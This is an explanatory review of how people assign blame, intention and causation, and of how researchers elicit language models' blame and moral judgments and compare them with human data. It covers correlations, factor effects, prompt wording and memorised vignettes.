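# How language models assign blame, intention and responsibility

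## How people decide whom to blame

Blame is a graded judgment that an agent is at fault for a harm or for breaking a norm. Psychologists have studied these judgments since Jean Piaget's work with children in the 1930s. People now also ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, who was at fault, whether someone acted intentionally, and whether they should have known what would happen. Comparing the models' answers with human ones requires an account of how people assign blame, and psychologists have proposed several conflicting accounts.

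### One accident, step by step

Suppose a flowerpot falls from a balcony and dents a parked car. In *A Theory of Blame*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014) propose that an onlooker answers a small set of questions about such an event, normally in the same order. They call this the path model of blame.

An onlooker who sees a dented car roof first notices that it violates a norm against damaging other people's cars, and does so quickly. Malle and colleagues regard this step as undemanding because psychopaths, and patients whose emotions brain damage has blunted, still recognise violations and tell one kind from another. At this point the onlooker thinks only that something bad has happened and does not yet blame anyone.

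The onlooker next considers what caused the pot to fall. If a gust took it, the onlooker may feel annoyed, or sorry for the car's owner, but the process ends there. If the tenant upstairs knocked it off while watering, the process continues, even if the railing was loose and she played only a small part in the fall. She must also be an agent to whom norms apply, someone who can understand them and use them to guide her conduct. A toddler who pushed the pot doesn't meet this condition, so the onlooker turns to whoever should have been watching the child.

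Whether the tenant acted intentionally decides what the onlooker asks next. In ordinary usage, on the research that Malle and colleagues draw on, an intentional act involves a desire for the outcome, a belief that the act will bring it about, an intention to act, the skill to do it and awareness of doing it. (The judgment has oddities of its own, among them the side-effect effect: people tend to call a foreseen harmful side effect intentional but a foreseen helpful one unintentional.)

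When people think someone caused harm on purpose, they consider the person's reasons before deciding how much to blame them. Suppose a woman throws a pot that dents the roof of a car. If she was trying to stop a thief from forcing the car door and had nothing else to hand, people will blame her little. If she threw it because the car's owner had taken her parking space, they will blame her about as much as they would blame anyone for denting a roof. The throw and the damage are the same in both cases, so the difference in blame comes only from her reason.

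If she instead knocked the pot off by accident, she had no reasons for denting the car, so the onlooker asks what she should have done (her obligation) and what she could have done (her capacity). A tenant who keeps pots above a street has a duty to secure them that a dinner guest brushing past does not share, or not to the same degree. Capacity here means being able both to foresee the harm and to physically prevent it. The onlooker blames her more if the pot had wobbled all week, and little or not at all if a hidden bolt had rusted through. Knowledge can also create a duty, so a guest who notices the wobble ought at least to mention it. Failing to foresee what one could have foreseen is the core of negligence, the lowest of the criminal law's four culpability levels, below recklessness, knowledge and purpose.

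Guglielmo and Malle tested whether people ask these questions in this order. In one experiment, participants read about bad events and could ask whatever they liked. In another, the experimenters offered pieces of information, which participants accepted or refused. In both, people sought information about cause first, then about intentionality, and then about reasons if they knew the act was intentional. The pattern held in the second experiment even when participants had two seconds to decide. After unintentional events, people often asked about prevention, but they also asked about background details and other people who might be involved, so these results fit the predicted order less closely. Monroe and Malle studied how people revise their blame. Participants who read that "Eric broke Monica's arm" mostly assumed an accident. Those who then learned Eric's reason for doing it took longer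 to update their blame than those who learned more about whether he could have prevented it, as one would expect if they had to return to the question of intentionality and then consider reasons instead of prevention.

This evidence is decent, but the tests of the whole sequence come from the laboratory that proposed it, and there is little direct evidence on obligation because most experimenters hold it constant. The order may also matter less when a story supplies everything at once, as when readers infer from "he forgot his wife's birthday" both that the lapse was unintentional and that the man had a duty to remember.

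### Wrongness, permission, cause and punishment

We can ask whether it was wrong for the tenant to throw the pot, whether it was permissible, whether she caused the dent, how much blame she deserves and what punishment she should get. These are different questions, and people answer them differently.

People judge acts to be wrong or permissible, but they blame a person, and Malle and colleagues add that blame needs grounds. Someone can say of an act, "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but others won't accept that answer about whether a particular man deserves blame. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the path model, links this demand for grounds to the harm blaming does to the critic, the target and the community, which leads communities to set standards of evidence for blame.

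Causal responsibility means only that something caused an outcome, as when people blame the rain for a cancelled picnic. Malle and colleagues leave the word "responsibility" on its own out of the path model because they consider it "hopelessly equivocal". Researchers have used it for causation, duty, intention and blame itself, and some told their participants that responsibility meant blame while others told theirs the reverse. A person can also be legally responsible without being to blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, gives the example of a food-plant manager whom the law holds strictly liable for tainted meat although he took every precaution.

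When people decide how much to punish someone, they weigh the results of the action heavily. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) opens with two drunk drivers in Massachusetts who lose control on the same icy roads. The one who hits a tree can expect a $250 fine, while the one who hits a girl faces at least two and a half years in prison.

Cushman measured these differences using vignettes, short written stories that come in versions differing in one or a few details. In one, Jenny is welding in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or does not, either believes the heat will reach it or does not, and either burns it or does not, which makes eight versions. Cushman used eight such stories. Online volunteers rated each agent on a seven-point scale, and each volunteer answered only one kind of question. The table shows the share of the variation in average ratings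 that each factor (each varied feature of the story) explained.

| Question | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

So whether the hand got burnt barely affects how wrong people judge the act to be, but it matters a good deal for blame. Belief outweighs desire throughout. This fits intuition, since serving a cake one believes to be poisoned is wrong whether or not one hopes the guest will die. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, still say that people weigh mental states and outcomes differently depending on whether they are judging wrongness, blame or punishment, and add that outcomes can change what people think the agent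 had in mind.

Cushman warned, based on his results, that researchers should not compare studies without checking which kind of judgment each one measured. The same warning applies to studies of language models. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, for example, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) asked people and two language models whether an act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. Agreement on those questions would not show that the models also assign blame as people do, because outcomes affect judgments of blame but hardly affect judgments of permissibility.

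### Where the rival accounts disagree

Cushman attributes his results to two processes. One starts with the action, examines the mental state behind it and produces judgments of wrongness and permissibility. The other starts with a harm, looks for whoever caused it and contributes to judgments of blame and punishment, which the first process then constrains. Participants blamed Jenny even when she tried to burn someone and failed, and her beliefs and desires affected their judgments as much as when someone was burnt. Much earlier psychology had treated causing harm as a precondition of blame, which implies that she should not be blamed for a failed attempt.

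The most distinctive prediction of the two-process account is, strangely, that people blame someone less for a failed attempt at harm if the same harm happens anyway from another cause. Suppose the tenant hurls her pot at the car and misses, but a loose roof tile happens to smash the same car. Cushman expects people to blame her less than if the car were undamaged, because they look for the cause of the damage, find the tile, and overlook her malice. He calls this blame blocking. He tested it with a story about a runner, Brown, who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad in the false belief that they will kill him. In one version the rival is unharmed, and in the other he dies of an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. When the rival died, 34.5% of participants gave Brown no prison time, compared with 19.5% when the rival was unharmed. The gap was wider in a second sample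 (45% against 16%). Participants who did punish Brown punished him about equally in both versions. The path model doesn't obviously explain why an unrelated death would make people more lenient toward him. However, as Cushman points out, the experiment used only one pair of stories.

Malle and colleagues accept the distinction between wrongness and blame, but argue that Cushman's account is too coarse for accidents, where he predicts only that blame will be low. Blame for the wobbling pot and blame for the rusted bolt differ a great deal because of obligation and capacity, which his two-process account leaves out. The account also doesn't separate good reasons from bad ones, so it gives the same result for the tenant who stopped a thief and the tenant who wanted revenge. Both objections seem right, but they show only that the theory is incomplete and don't explain the case of the poppy seeds.

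Alicke's challenge is more fundamental, because in his culpable control account the wish to blame comes before the review of the evidence. Much as in the path model, observers assess how far the agent's mind controlled the behaviour, how far the behaviour controlled the outcome, and how far the agent wanted and foresaw that outcome. But they also make what Alicke calls spontaneous evaluations, which are quick feelings of like or dislike towards the event and the people in it. A negative evaluation makes observers want to blame, and they then review the evidence in a way that supports blame. They may demand less proof, exaggerate the agent's control, or look for incriminating facts. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, still hold that this "blame validation" can overwhelm the tendency to make allowances.

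Alicke's *Culpable Causation* (1992) is the best-known demonstration and predates the theory. In the study, 174 students read about John, who injures another driver at an intersection while driving at about 40 miles an hour in a 30 zone. His driving was the same in both versions of the story, but half the students read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and half that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. John was named as the primary cause of the crash by 43 of the 87 students who read about the present and 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine. On a scale from 0 to 10, his rating as a cause was 5.70 with the present and 6.50 with the cocaine, and his rating for responsibility was 6.10 and 6.98.

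If blame simply followed from cause, the driver's motive should not have changed participants' judgments of cause, because it had no effect on the crash. Malle and colleagues answer that participants may have treated the motive as relevant evidence. They may see a man rushing to hide cocaine as more reckless at the wheel, and nobody asked whether they did. Monroe and Malle also found that people lower their blame on hearing mitigating facts as readily as they raise it on hearing aggravating ones, which is hard to reconcile with a standing wish to blame. The reply about motive is fair, but it makes the path model difficult to refute, since almost any detail about a person can count as a clue to how carefully he behaves. To distinguish the accounts, experimenters would need a detail that makes the agent dislikable but gives no such clue. Malle and colleagues doubt that experimenters have managed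 to write one.

In *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, Bernard Weiner (1985) argues that the causes people perceive share three properties: where the cause lies, how stable it is and whether someone could control it. In later work he made controllability the main ground for holding a person responsible. As Reisenzein (2014) summarises the theory, people feel anger at someone whose plight has a controllable cause and pity when the cause is uncontrollable, and the feeling affects whether they help. People would sympathise with a tenant who fell against the pot during a seizure, but not with one who fell against it drunk.

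Weiner therefore disagrees with Alicke about timing, because he thinks the judgment produces the anger, while Alicke thinks dislike can come first and bias the judgment. He differs less from the path model. Malle and colleagues take from Weiner the case of a person whose obesity has a medical cause, whom people do not blame. But if a change of diet would counteract the condition, people may blame the person for not trying it, even though the original cause is still uncontrollable. In their view, blame therefore depends on whether the agent had a reasonable way to prevent the outcome, and a controllable cause is only the most common case of this.

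All of these accounts must explain moral luck, the difference in blame between agents who acted alike but whose acts turned out differently by chance. For example, the pot might have landed on the pavement or on a child. In Cushman's account, the outcome affects judgments directly. In Alicke's, it provokes feelings that then influence the other judgments, while for Malle and colleagues it serves mostly as evidence of carelessness. Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, tested these views in two experiments, with 300 and 241 participants, about a householder who confronts a suspected intruder. Worse outcomes raised blame mainly because participants thought the householder more negligent, much as Malle and colleagues would expect, but in the second experiment the outcome also affected punishment directly. Something like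 Cushman's causal process may therefore operate, at least for punishment. The results don't rule out Alicke's account, which would hold that participants called the householder negligent to justify blame they had already assigned.

People may not follow the path model's steps in order. Spellman, in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, argues that blame, causal judgments and counterfactuals (claims about what would have happened had something been different) may influence one another repeatedly. Niemi and Young (2014), in *Blaming the Victim in the Case of Rape*, suggest that victim blaming may be an exception to the standard models. The path model is still the most useful list of what to vary in a story, even if people don't go through the steps in order.

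### Why a language model might judge as people do, and why it might not

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Repeatedly picking one and adding it to the text produces sentences. In pretraining, engineers adjust the numbers until the network predicts well across a vast amount of human writing. The pretrained model can continue a story but has no particular tendency to answer questions about it. In fine-tuning, engineers train the same network further, for example on sample answers and on ratings of which of two answers is better, so that it follows instructions and suits human preferences. The familiar chatbots run on fine-tuned models. Fränken and colleagues note that developers do not program such systems with moral rules, and that whatever moral sense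 the systems have comes from the training data and the optimisation.

There is a decent case that learning to predict human writing would be enough to reproduce the human pattern of blame. If Malle and colleagues are right that blame needs grounds, people who blame someone in writing will tend to mention causes, intentions, excuses and duties alongside the verdict. A network trained on that text will predict verdicts better if it learns how they relate to those grounds. It can learn biases in the same way. If writers are readier to call the cocaine driver the cause of the crash, a network can learn that habit from them without any dislike of drug users or wish to blame. A language model whose ratings look like Alicke's data would therefore be weak evidence that anything like Alicke's mechanism produced them.

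Fränken and colleagues compared human ratings of ten mild dilemmas with those of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, two language models from 2023 that newer ones have since replaced, and found some similarities. Both people and models rated an act as less permissible, and the harm as more intended, when the harm was a means to the agent's goal rather than a side effect, and also when it was avoidable. But the models' ratings of intention and permissibility were less closely related than people's, and GPT-4 had helped write the dilemmas.

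One reason for doubt is that the training text records the blame people chose to voice, whereas participants filling in a scale report judgments they might never have spoken aloud. Few people write about the flowerpot that nobody could have secured. Writers also use "wrong", "responsible" and "to blame" loosely, as researchers have done, so a language model might give nearly the same answer to all of Cushman's questions, even though his participants distinguished between them.

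Fine-tuning could shift the judgments again. Raters who prefer measured answers may teach a language model to spread blame evenly or avoid the ends of the scale. Raters who believe, on reflection, that luck should not affect blame may teach it to discount outcomes more than most people do when they react to a story. Comparing a pretrained model with its fine-tuned version on the same vignettes would reveal either change.

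Averages can also be misleading. When the hazelnuts killed the poisoner's rival, some of Cushman's participants let the poisoner off entirely, and the rest punished him as before. A language model that always gave a slightly milder punishment could match the human average while resembling neither group.

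## How a model's blame judgments are elicited and compared with people's

To study how a language model assigns blame, researchers usually borrow a psychology experiment. They give the model the same vignettes and question that people were given, and compare the answers. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, who surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the ethical competence of language models, describe such evaluations as focused mainly on whether models match human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. The results depend heavily on how researchers turn a model's output into a number and on which numbers they compare.

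### From a story to a rating

Suppose a model is given the story about the tenant and the flowerpot, followed by the question "How much blame does she deserve, from 1 to 9?" and an instruction to reply with a number only. The model assigns each of the nine digits a probability of being the next word. A researcher with access to these nine probabilities can rescale them to add up to one, then take the weighted average of the digits as the model's rating. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used a similar method for yes-or-no questions about 206 stories from published psychology papers. If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.2, for instance, its score is 0.6 divided by 0.8, or 0.75. They compared the models' scores with the answers of 25 people per story.

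Companies often don't release a model's word probabilities. Researchers then have to sample, which means sending the same prompt many times and averaging the replies. The replies differ because the model picks each word at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, sampled because they could not extract probabilities from any of their four models.

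Models do not always answer in the required form. In an experiment about deception, Claude 2.1 wrote prose 73% of the time instead of choosing an option, and Llama 2 did so every time. Claude 2.1 also gave no usable answer to any story about sexual consent. These missing answers are unlikely to be random. If training makes a model avoid a subject, its answers to stories about that subject will be missing, and its average will cover only the other stories.

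### Correlation and factor effects

Once every story has a human average and a model average, researchers most often compute the correlation between the two sets of averages. The correlation is 1 when the two sets rise together along a straight line, and 0 when they have no linear relation. Researchers can instead estimate how much each factor changes the judgment, separately for people and for the model, and compare the results.

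These two comparisons can give very different results. For example, the flowerpot story can have four versions, in which the tenant either knocks the pot off by accident or throws it at the car, and the pot either misses the car or dents its roof. The ratings below are invented.

| Story | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accident, no damage | 2 | 1 |
| Accident, car dented | 3 | 1 |
| Thrown, no damage | 6 | 9 |
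| Thrown, car dented | 7 | 9 |

The model's ratings correlate with people's at 0.97, but they differ in ways the correlation doesn't show. A dent in the car raises people's blame ratings by 1 point and leaves the model's unchanged. Intent raises people's ratings by 4 points and the model's by 8. The correlation stays high because intent accounts for sixteen seventeenths of the variation in people's ratings, so a model whose ratings depend only on intent can still correlate closely with them. Doubling the effect of intent only stretches the scale, which doesn't change a correlation. Even a model that rated the stories 3, 2, 7 and 6, blaming the tenant less whenever she did damage, would correlate with people at 0.88.

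The technical name for a factor effect is the average marginal component effect. Nie and colleagues estimate it as a difference between two means, which can be written as

$$\Delta_j=\frac{\sum_{k,n}T_{jk}\,Y_{kn}}{\sum_{k,n}T_{jk}}-\frac{\sum_{k,n}(1-T_{jk})\,Y_{kn}}{\sum_{k,n}(1-T_{jk})}$$

where $Y_{kn}$ is the $n$-th answer to story $k$, and $T_{jk}$ is 1 if factor $j$ is present in that story and 0 if it is absent. In words, average all the answers to stories that have the factor and subtract the average of all the answers to stories that lack it. For damage in the table, people's effect is (3 + 7)/2 − (2 + 6)/2 = 1, and the model's is (1 + 9)/2 − (1 + 9)/2 = 0.

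The subtraction isolates a factor only if the stories are otherwise balanced. The four flowerpot stories are balanced because each combination of factors appears once. In a collection drawn from many papers, like the one in *MoCa*, stories about avoidable harm may also differ from stories about inevitable harm in other ways, in which case the result reflects several factors at once. An average can also hide an interaction, for example if damage raised blame only when the tenant threw the pot. The measure is still more informative than overall agreement, which improved with newer models in *MoCa* even though those models still weighed factors quite differently from people.

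Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, largely avoid the problem of balance by comparing each dilemma with an edited copy of itself in which, for example, a stranger becomes a family member. They asked 22 models whether to keep or break a moral rule, and put 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people. GPT-4o mini agreed with people on 65% of the unedited dilemmas, and OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a small open model, on only 35%. But for two of the three kinds of edit, the small model's shifts between versions matched people's more closely than GPT-4o mini's did. They conclude that agreement on the original dilemmas does not imply a human-like response to the changes. That is plausible, but each rank correlation they list is based on at most 20 dilemmas, so values below about 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero, and most of the listed values are below that.

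### High correlations and changed wording

The best-known figure in this literature is the 0.95 correlation between GPT-3.5's ratings and average human ratings of 464 short descriptions of behaviour, reported in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took the descriptions from five published papers and gave the model 16 rated examples first. They called the finding "just one anecdote" and reported exceptions. For instance, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. The descriptions ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, so a model could reach a high correlation largely by telling good deeds from bad ones.

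A later study compared GPT-4o and the same version of GPT-3.5 with 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse, so their scale was stretched like the one in the invented example.

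Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether a model's ratings follow the meaning of a sentence or its familiar wording. They took 30 of the descriptions that Dillion and colleagues had used and changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, so that each sentence looked much the same but meant something else. The study had 374 American participants, who rated either the originals or the rewordings from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four of the changes had these results:

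| Original and reworded act | People | GPT-4 (mini version) |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win / running on the course to win | −2.51 / 1.22 | −3.80 / −3.90 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

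For the original sentences, all four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. For the reworded sentences, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. The rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, GPT-4 mini's by 0.42 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 further trained on about ten million human answers from psychology experiments. Its ratings changed by 1.25 points, so the extra training made hardly any difference.

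Some of the gap probably comes from strange items. One reworded sentence has a man blocking his wife from leaving Earth, and another has someone closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. People's ratings of these varied widely, and an average near the midpoint may reflect confusion more than a new moral judgment. Strange wording doesn't explain a model's rating of −3.90 for running a marathon honestly, but the models are old, and current ones may well read such sentences correctly.

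More recent evidence suggests that, in general, models still predict people's answers less well than a second group of people does. *CogGym* (2026) compared people and models across many experiments on cognition, and repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new human averages fitted the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84 (1 would be a perfect fit), compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most studies lack this human benchmark, and a model's correlation with people means little without it. The experiments in *CogGym* are not specifically about blame, so the gap for blame could be larger or smaller.

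### Exaggerated effects and narrower spread

Almeida and colleagues made both kinds of comparison on a broader set of moral and legal questions. They repeated eight existing experiments, on intention, deception, moral values, rule-breaking, hindsight (two experiments), consent and causation. They collected about 100 responses per experiment from each of GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2, or 200 for consent. Correlations with human averages varied widely between experiments, from 0.58 to 0.96 for GPT-4 and from −0.01 to 0.86 for Claude 2.1, so a single figure for how well a model matches human moral judgment would mean very little.

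The factors that affected people's answers usually affected the models' answers too, and often by more. Part of this exaggeration arises because Almeida and colleagues measured effects relative to the spread of answers, as psychologists commonly do, and the models' answers varied less. Suppose a factor raises blame by one point. If the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of an answer from the average) is 2, the standardised effect is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the standardised effect is 2. Comparing effects in raw points, as in the formula above, avoids this problem. But the gap between averages was sometimes larger for models even in raw points, for example when a model always chose the side that only a majority of people had chosen.

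GPT-4's answers varied less than people's in all but one of the experiments. In the deception experiment, where answers were scored 0, 1 or 2, the average standard deviation was 0.16 for GPT-4 and 0.53 for people, and GPT-4 gave the same answer every time in six of the nine stories. Almeida and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect. The term comes from earlier work on GPT-3, which answered debatable questions almost as uniformly as people would answer a sum.

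The spread is harder to interpret. Dillion and colleagues say that any given model can act as only a single participant, so a hundred replies from one model are not equivalent to replies from a hundred people. The spread also depends on temperature, which Almeida and colleagues chose for each model after brief trials. They raised it above the default for GPT-4 to get more varied answers but still got mostly uniform ones, so the direction of the finding seems reliable, though its exact size is less certain.

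### Vignettes the model has already read

Famous vignettes appear widely online, often with their results, so a model may reproduce the published answer without any sensitivity to the details of the story. Models have learned a good deal of psychological test material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four widely used questionnaires and found that models could accurately recall questions, had learned how the scoring worked, and could adjust their answers to reach a target score. The study did not test stories about blame.

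Models do not seem to need memorisation to match people's judgments closely. Almeida and colleagues found a close match on the deception experiment, which was still an unpublished manuscript, and, for most models, on a hindsight experiment published only in 2023. In *CogGym*, models without internet access had to name the paper an experiment came from. Proprietary models gave the exact title 3.26% of the time and open ones 0.11%, and recognising the source did not appear to affect how well a model fitted the human data. However, a model could have learned a paper's results without being able to recall its title.

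The rewording experiment suggests that a model can be misled by a sentence's resemblance to familiar ones, even if it hasn't stored that sentence. New vignettes guard against stored answers, but to detect reliance on resemblance, researchers have to change the meaning while keeping most of the words.

### The wording of the question

In the trolley problem, someone must decide whether to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley, killing one person to save several. In the footbridge version, saving them requires pushing someone into the trolley's path. In 2025 Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported that o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, gave more utilitarian answers (ones that favour saving more people) than GPT-4o, which does not write out intermediate steps.

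Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the study with four OpenAI models and several wordings. With the original wording, which only named the trolley problem and asked "Should I pull the lever?", GPT-4o said yes in 14% of replies and refused or gave no clear answer in 69%. It said yes in 100% of replies when the prompt described the situation in full, and in 99% when the prompt asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. The 14% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how GPT-4o weighs lives, and GPT-4o no longer differed from reasoning models on this dilemma when given the better prompts.

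Himmelreich attributes the refusals to the phrase "Should I", which asks for advice and may trigger safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because the full description kept the request for advice and replaced only the opening reference to the trolley problem. "Is it morally permissible?" also asks something different from "Should I?". On the footbridge dilemma, 92% of GPT-4o mini's replies were yes when the question was whether pushing is permissible, compared with at most 7% under the other wordings. Those answers are compatible, since someone can think an act is permissible without recommending it.

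Answers also varied by date. The same version of GPT-4o, given the same prompt, answered yes to the lever question in 30% of replies on 5 March 2026 and 14% nine days later. Himmelreich suspects a change in the filtering software around the model but could not confirm it. He recommends using several wordings, repeating measurements over time and analysing refusals instead of discarding them.

Sauter and Schirmer use three phrasings, two orders of the answer options and ten repetitions, which makes 60 replies per dilemma. Averaging over these reduces the influence of any one phrasing. Choosing the single prompt that produces the most agreement with people would overstate how closely the model matches them. In *MoCa*, agreement between a version of GPT-3.5 and people on moral stories ranged from 18.5% to 37.1%, depending on which one-line persona description was added.

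Changing the task can also change how well a model appears to reason. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used 100 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Three recent models scored between 68% and 72% against these lists when they gave open-ended answers. When the models wrote such lists themselves, they covered between 83.6% and 89.0% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar conclude that earlier tests underrated the models. However, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, covered 85.7%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the listing task does little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. It also doesn't test how much weight a model gives each point. A model could list both intent and outcome as relevant and still rate the flowerpot stories 1, 1, 9 and 9.

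### Models as stand-ins for participants

Some psychologists want to use these methods to avoid having to recruit people. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives* cites a study in which model responses cost $2,125, where human participants would have cost an estimated $375,000. Dillion and colleagues add that models can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue. They suggest using models to refine hypotheses, try out test items and corroborate human results, and expect them to supplement human participants but never fully replace them. They also warn that models mostly reflect Western English speakers and tend to give the most common opinion instead of the range of opinions people hold.

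Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2023), in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants*, reply that none of these uses amounts to replacement. They argue that generating hypotheses never required participants, and that a fluent text processor is a poor guide to where readers get confused, which is what trying out items is meant to reveal. Their main argument is that when a model gives a surprising answer to a new vignette, researchers can find out whether it reflects something true about people or is an error only by asking people. They add that moral opinion changes, sometimes quickly, so even a much better model would reflect past opinion. Schröder and colleagues likewise want researchers to check models against human answers in every new application. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also warns against treating a match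 with human answers as an explanation of them.

The argument about new vignettes is hard to answer, because researchers lack human data for them. It has less force against using models for preliminary work, such as choosing which of fifty draft stories to test on people. But models' known errors can mislead researchers even there. Suppose a researcher uses a model to plan an experiment and gets the standardised effect of 2 from the earlier example, when the true effect among people is 0.5. By the usual rules for planning experiments, she would recruit about six participants for each version of the story, when she needed about 64.

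## Judging who or what caused the harm

In the path model, an onlooker works out what caused the harm before asking anything about the person who may have done it. Most harms have many causes, which makes this step harder. The flowerpot fell because the tenant knocked it, but also because the railing was loose and somebody had put a pot there. If any one of these had been missing, the car would be undamaged. People still tend to pick one as *the* cause, and language models given the same stories sometimes pick a different one.

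### Why people pick the event that broke a norm

When a dropped match starts a forest fire, people say the match caused it and don't mention the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Oxygen is always there, whereas lit matches are unusual. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, describe this as an effect of statistical norms, which concern what usually happens. Prescriptive norms concern what ought to happen, and breaking one has a similar effect. In a story they take from Knobe and Fraser, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take but professors may not. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and when the receptionist later needs to write down an important message, she has none left. Participants tended to say the professor caused the problem. They were less inclined to say so in a version where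 professors were allowed to take pens too.

The professors in this story took pens all the time, so Smith's act was forbidden but not unusual. Another experiment put the two kinds of norm in conflict. The assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while the professors always took them despite the rules. People still mostly named the professor as the cause. In a study of abortion and euthanasia, participants with opposite moral views also disagreed about what the people in the stories had caused.

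When one person breaks a norm, another person can also seem less of a cause. In one scenario, Suzy and Billy walk into a room at the same time and set off a motion detector that goes off only if two people are present. Participants rated Suzy as less of a cause when Billy should have stayed away than when he was supposed to be there, though she did the same thing in both versions. When one person was enough to set off the detector, whether Billy was supposed to be there made no difference to Suzy's rating.

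### A formula for causal strength

Icard and colleagues explain all this with counterfactuals. On their account, people judge causes by imagining other ways things could have gone, and they imagine normal events more readily than abnormal ones. To judge how far an event C caused an outcome E, a person imagines a version of events in which C either happens or doesn't. If it happens, the person lets the other circumstances vary and checks whether E still follows, which tests whether C was sufficient. If it doesn't happen, the person keeps everything else as it really was and checks whether E disappears, which tests whether C was necessary. The causal strength of C is the share of these checks that it passes:

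$$\text{strength}(C)=(1-P(C))\times N+P(C)\times S$$

Here $P(C)$ is the probability of imagining that C happens, $N$ is the probability that C passes the test of necessity, and $S$ is the probability that it passes the test of sufficiency.

Suppose A is the only other event, and both A and C happened. If the outcome requires both, removing C always removes the outcome, so $N$ is 1. C produces the outcome only when A also happens, so $S$ equals $P(A)$, and the formula becomes $1-P(C)(1-P(A))$. A less normal C has a lower $P(C)$ and therefore a higher strength. If either event is enough, $N$ is 0, because A would have produced the outcome anyway, and $S$ is 1. The strength is then $P(C)$, so a less normal C has a lower strength.

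In one of the stories they discuss, Alex tosses a coin and rolls two dice at the same time, gets heads and a total of 12, and wins a game. In one version he needed a total above 2, which has a probability of 35/36. In the other he needed a total above 11, which has a probability of 1/36. If he also needed heads, the strength of the dice roll is 1 − 35/36 × 1/2, or about 0.51, for the easy roll, and 1 − 1/36 × 1/2, or about 0.99, for the hard one. If either success was enough to win, the strength is 35/36 for the easy roll and 1/36 for the hard one.

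| Rule of the game | Strength of dice roll | Strength of coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Both needed, easy roll | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Both needed, hard roll | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Either enough, easy roll | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Either enough, hard roll | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The coin column follows the same pattern as Suzy's ratings, and earlier participants had judged the coin this way. The drop in the dice column from 0.97 to 0.03 was a new prediction that none of the earlier measures of causal strength Icard and colleagues examined would make. They tested it in two experiments, analysing answers from 426 people about forbidden acts and 370 about unlikely events. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that the person or event caused the outcome.

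| Story | Norm kept | Norm broken |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden act, both needed | 3.37 | 5.61 |
| Forbidden act, either enough | 4.18 | 3.25 |
| Unlikely event, both needed | 4.58 | 5.58 |
| Unlikely event, either enough | 4.67 | 3.89 |

For forbidden acts, $P(C)$ can't just be the chance that the act will happen, since people often break rules. Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, give the example of police who almost never respect defendants' rights. When the police violate a defendant's rights, it is natural to imagine them respecting those rights, because they ought to. This has some independent support, since people asked to suggest an alternative to a story tend to mention events that are common or proper.

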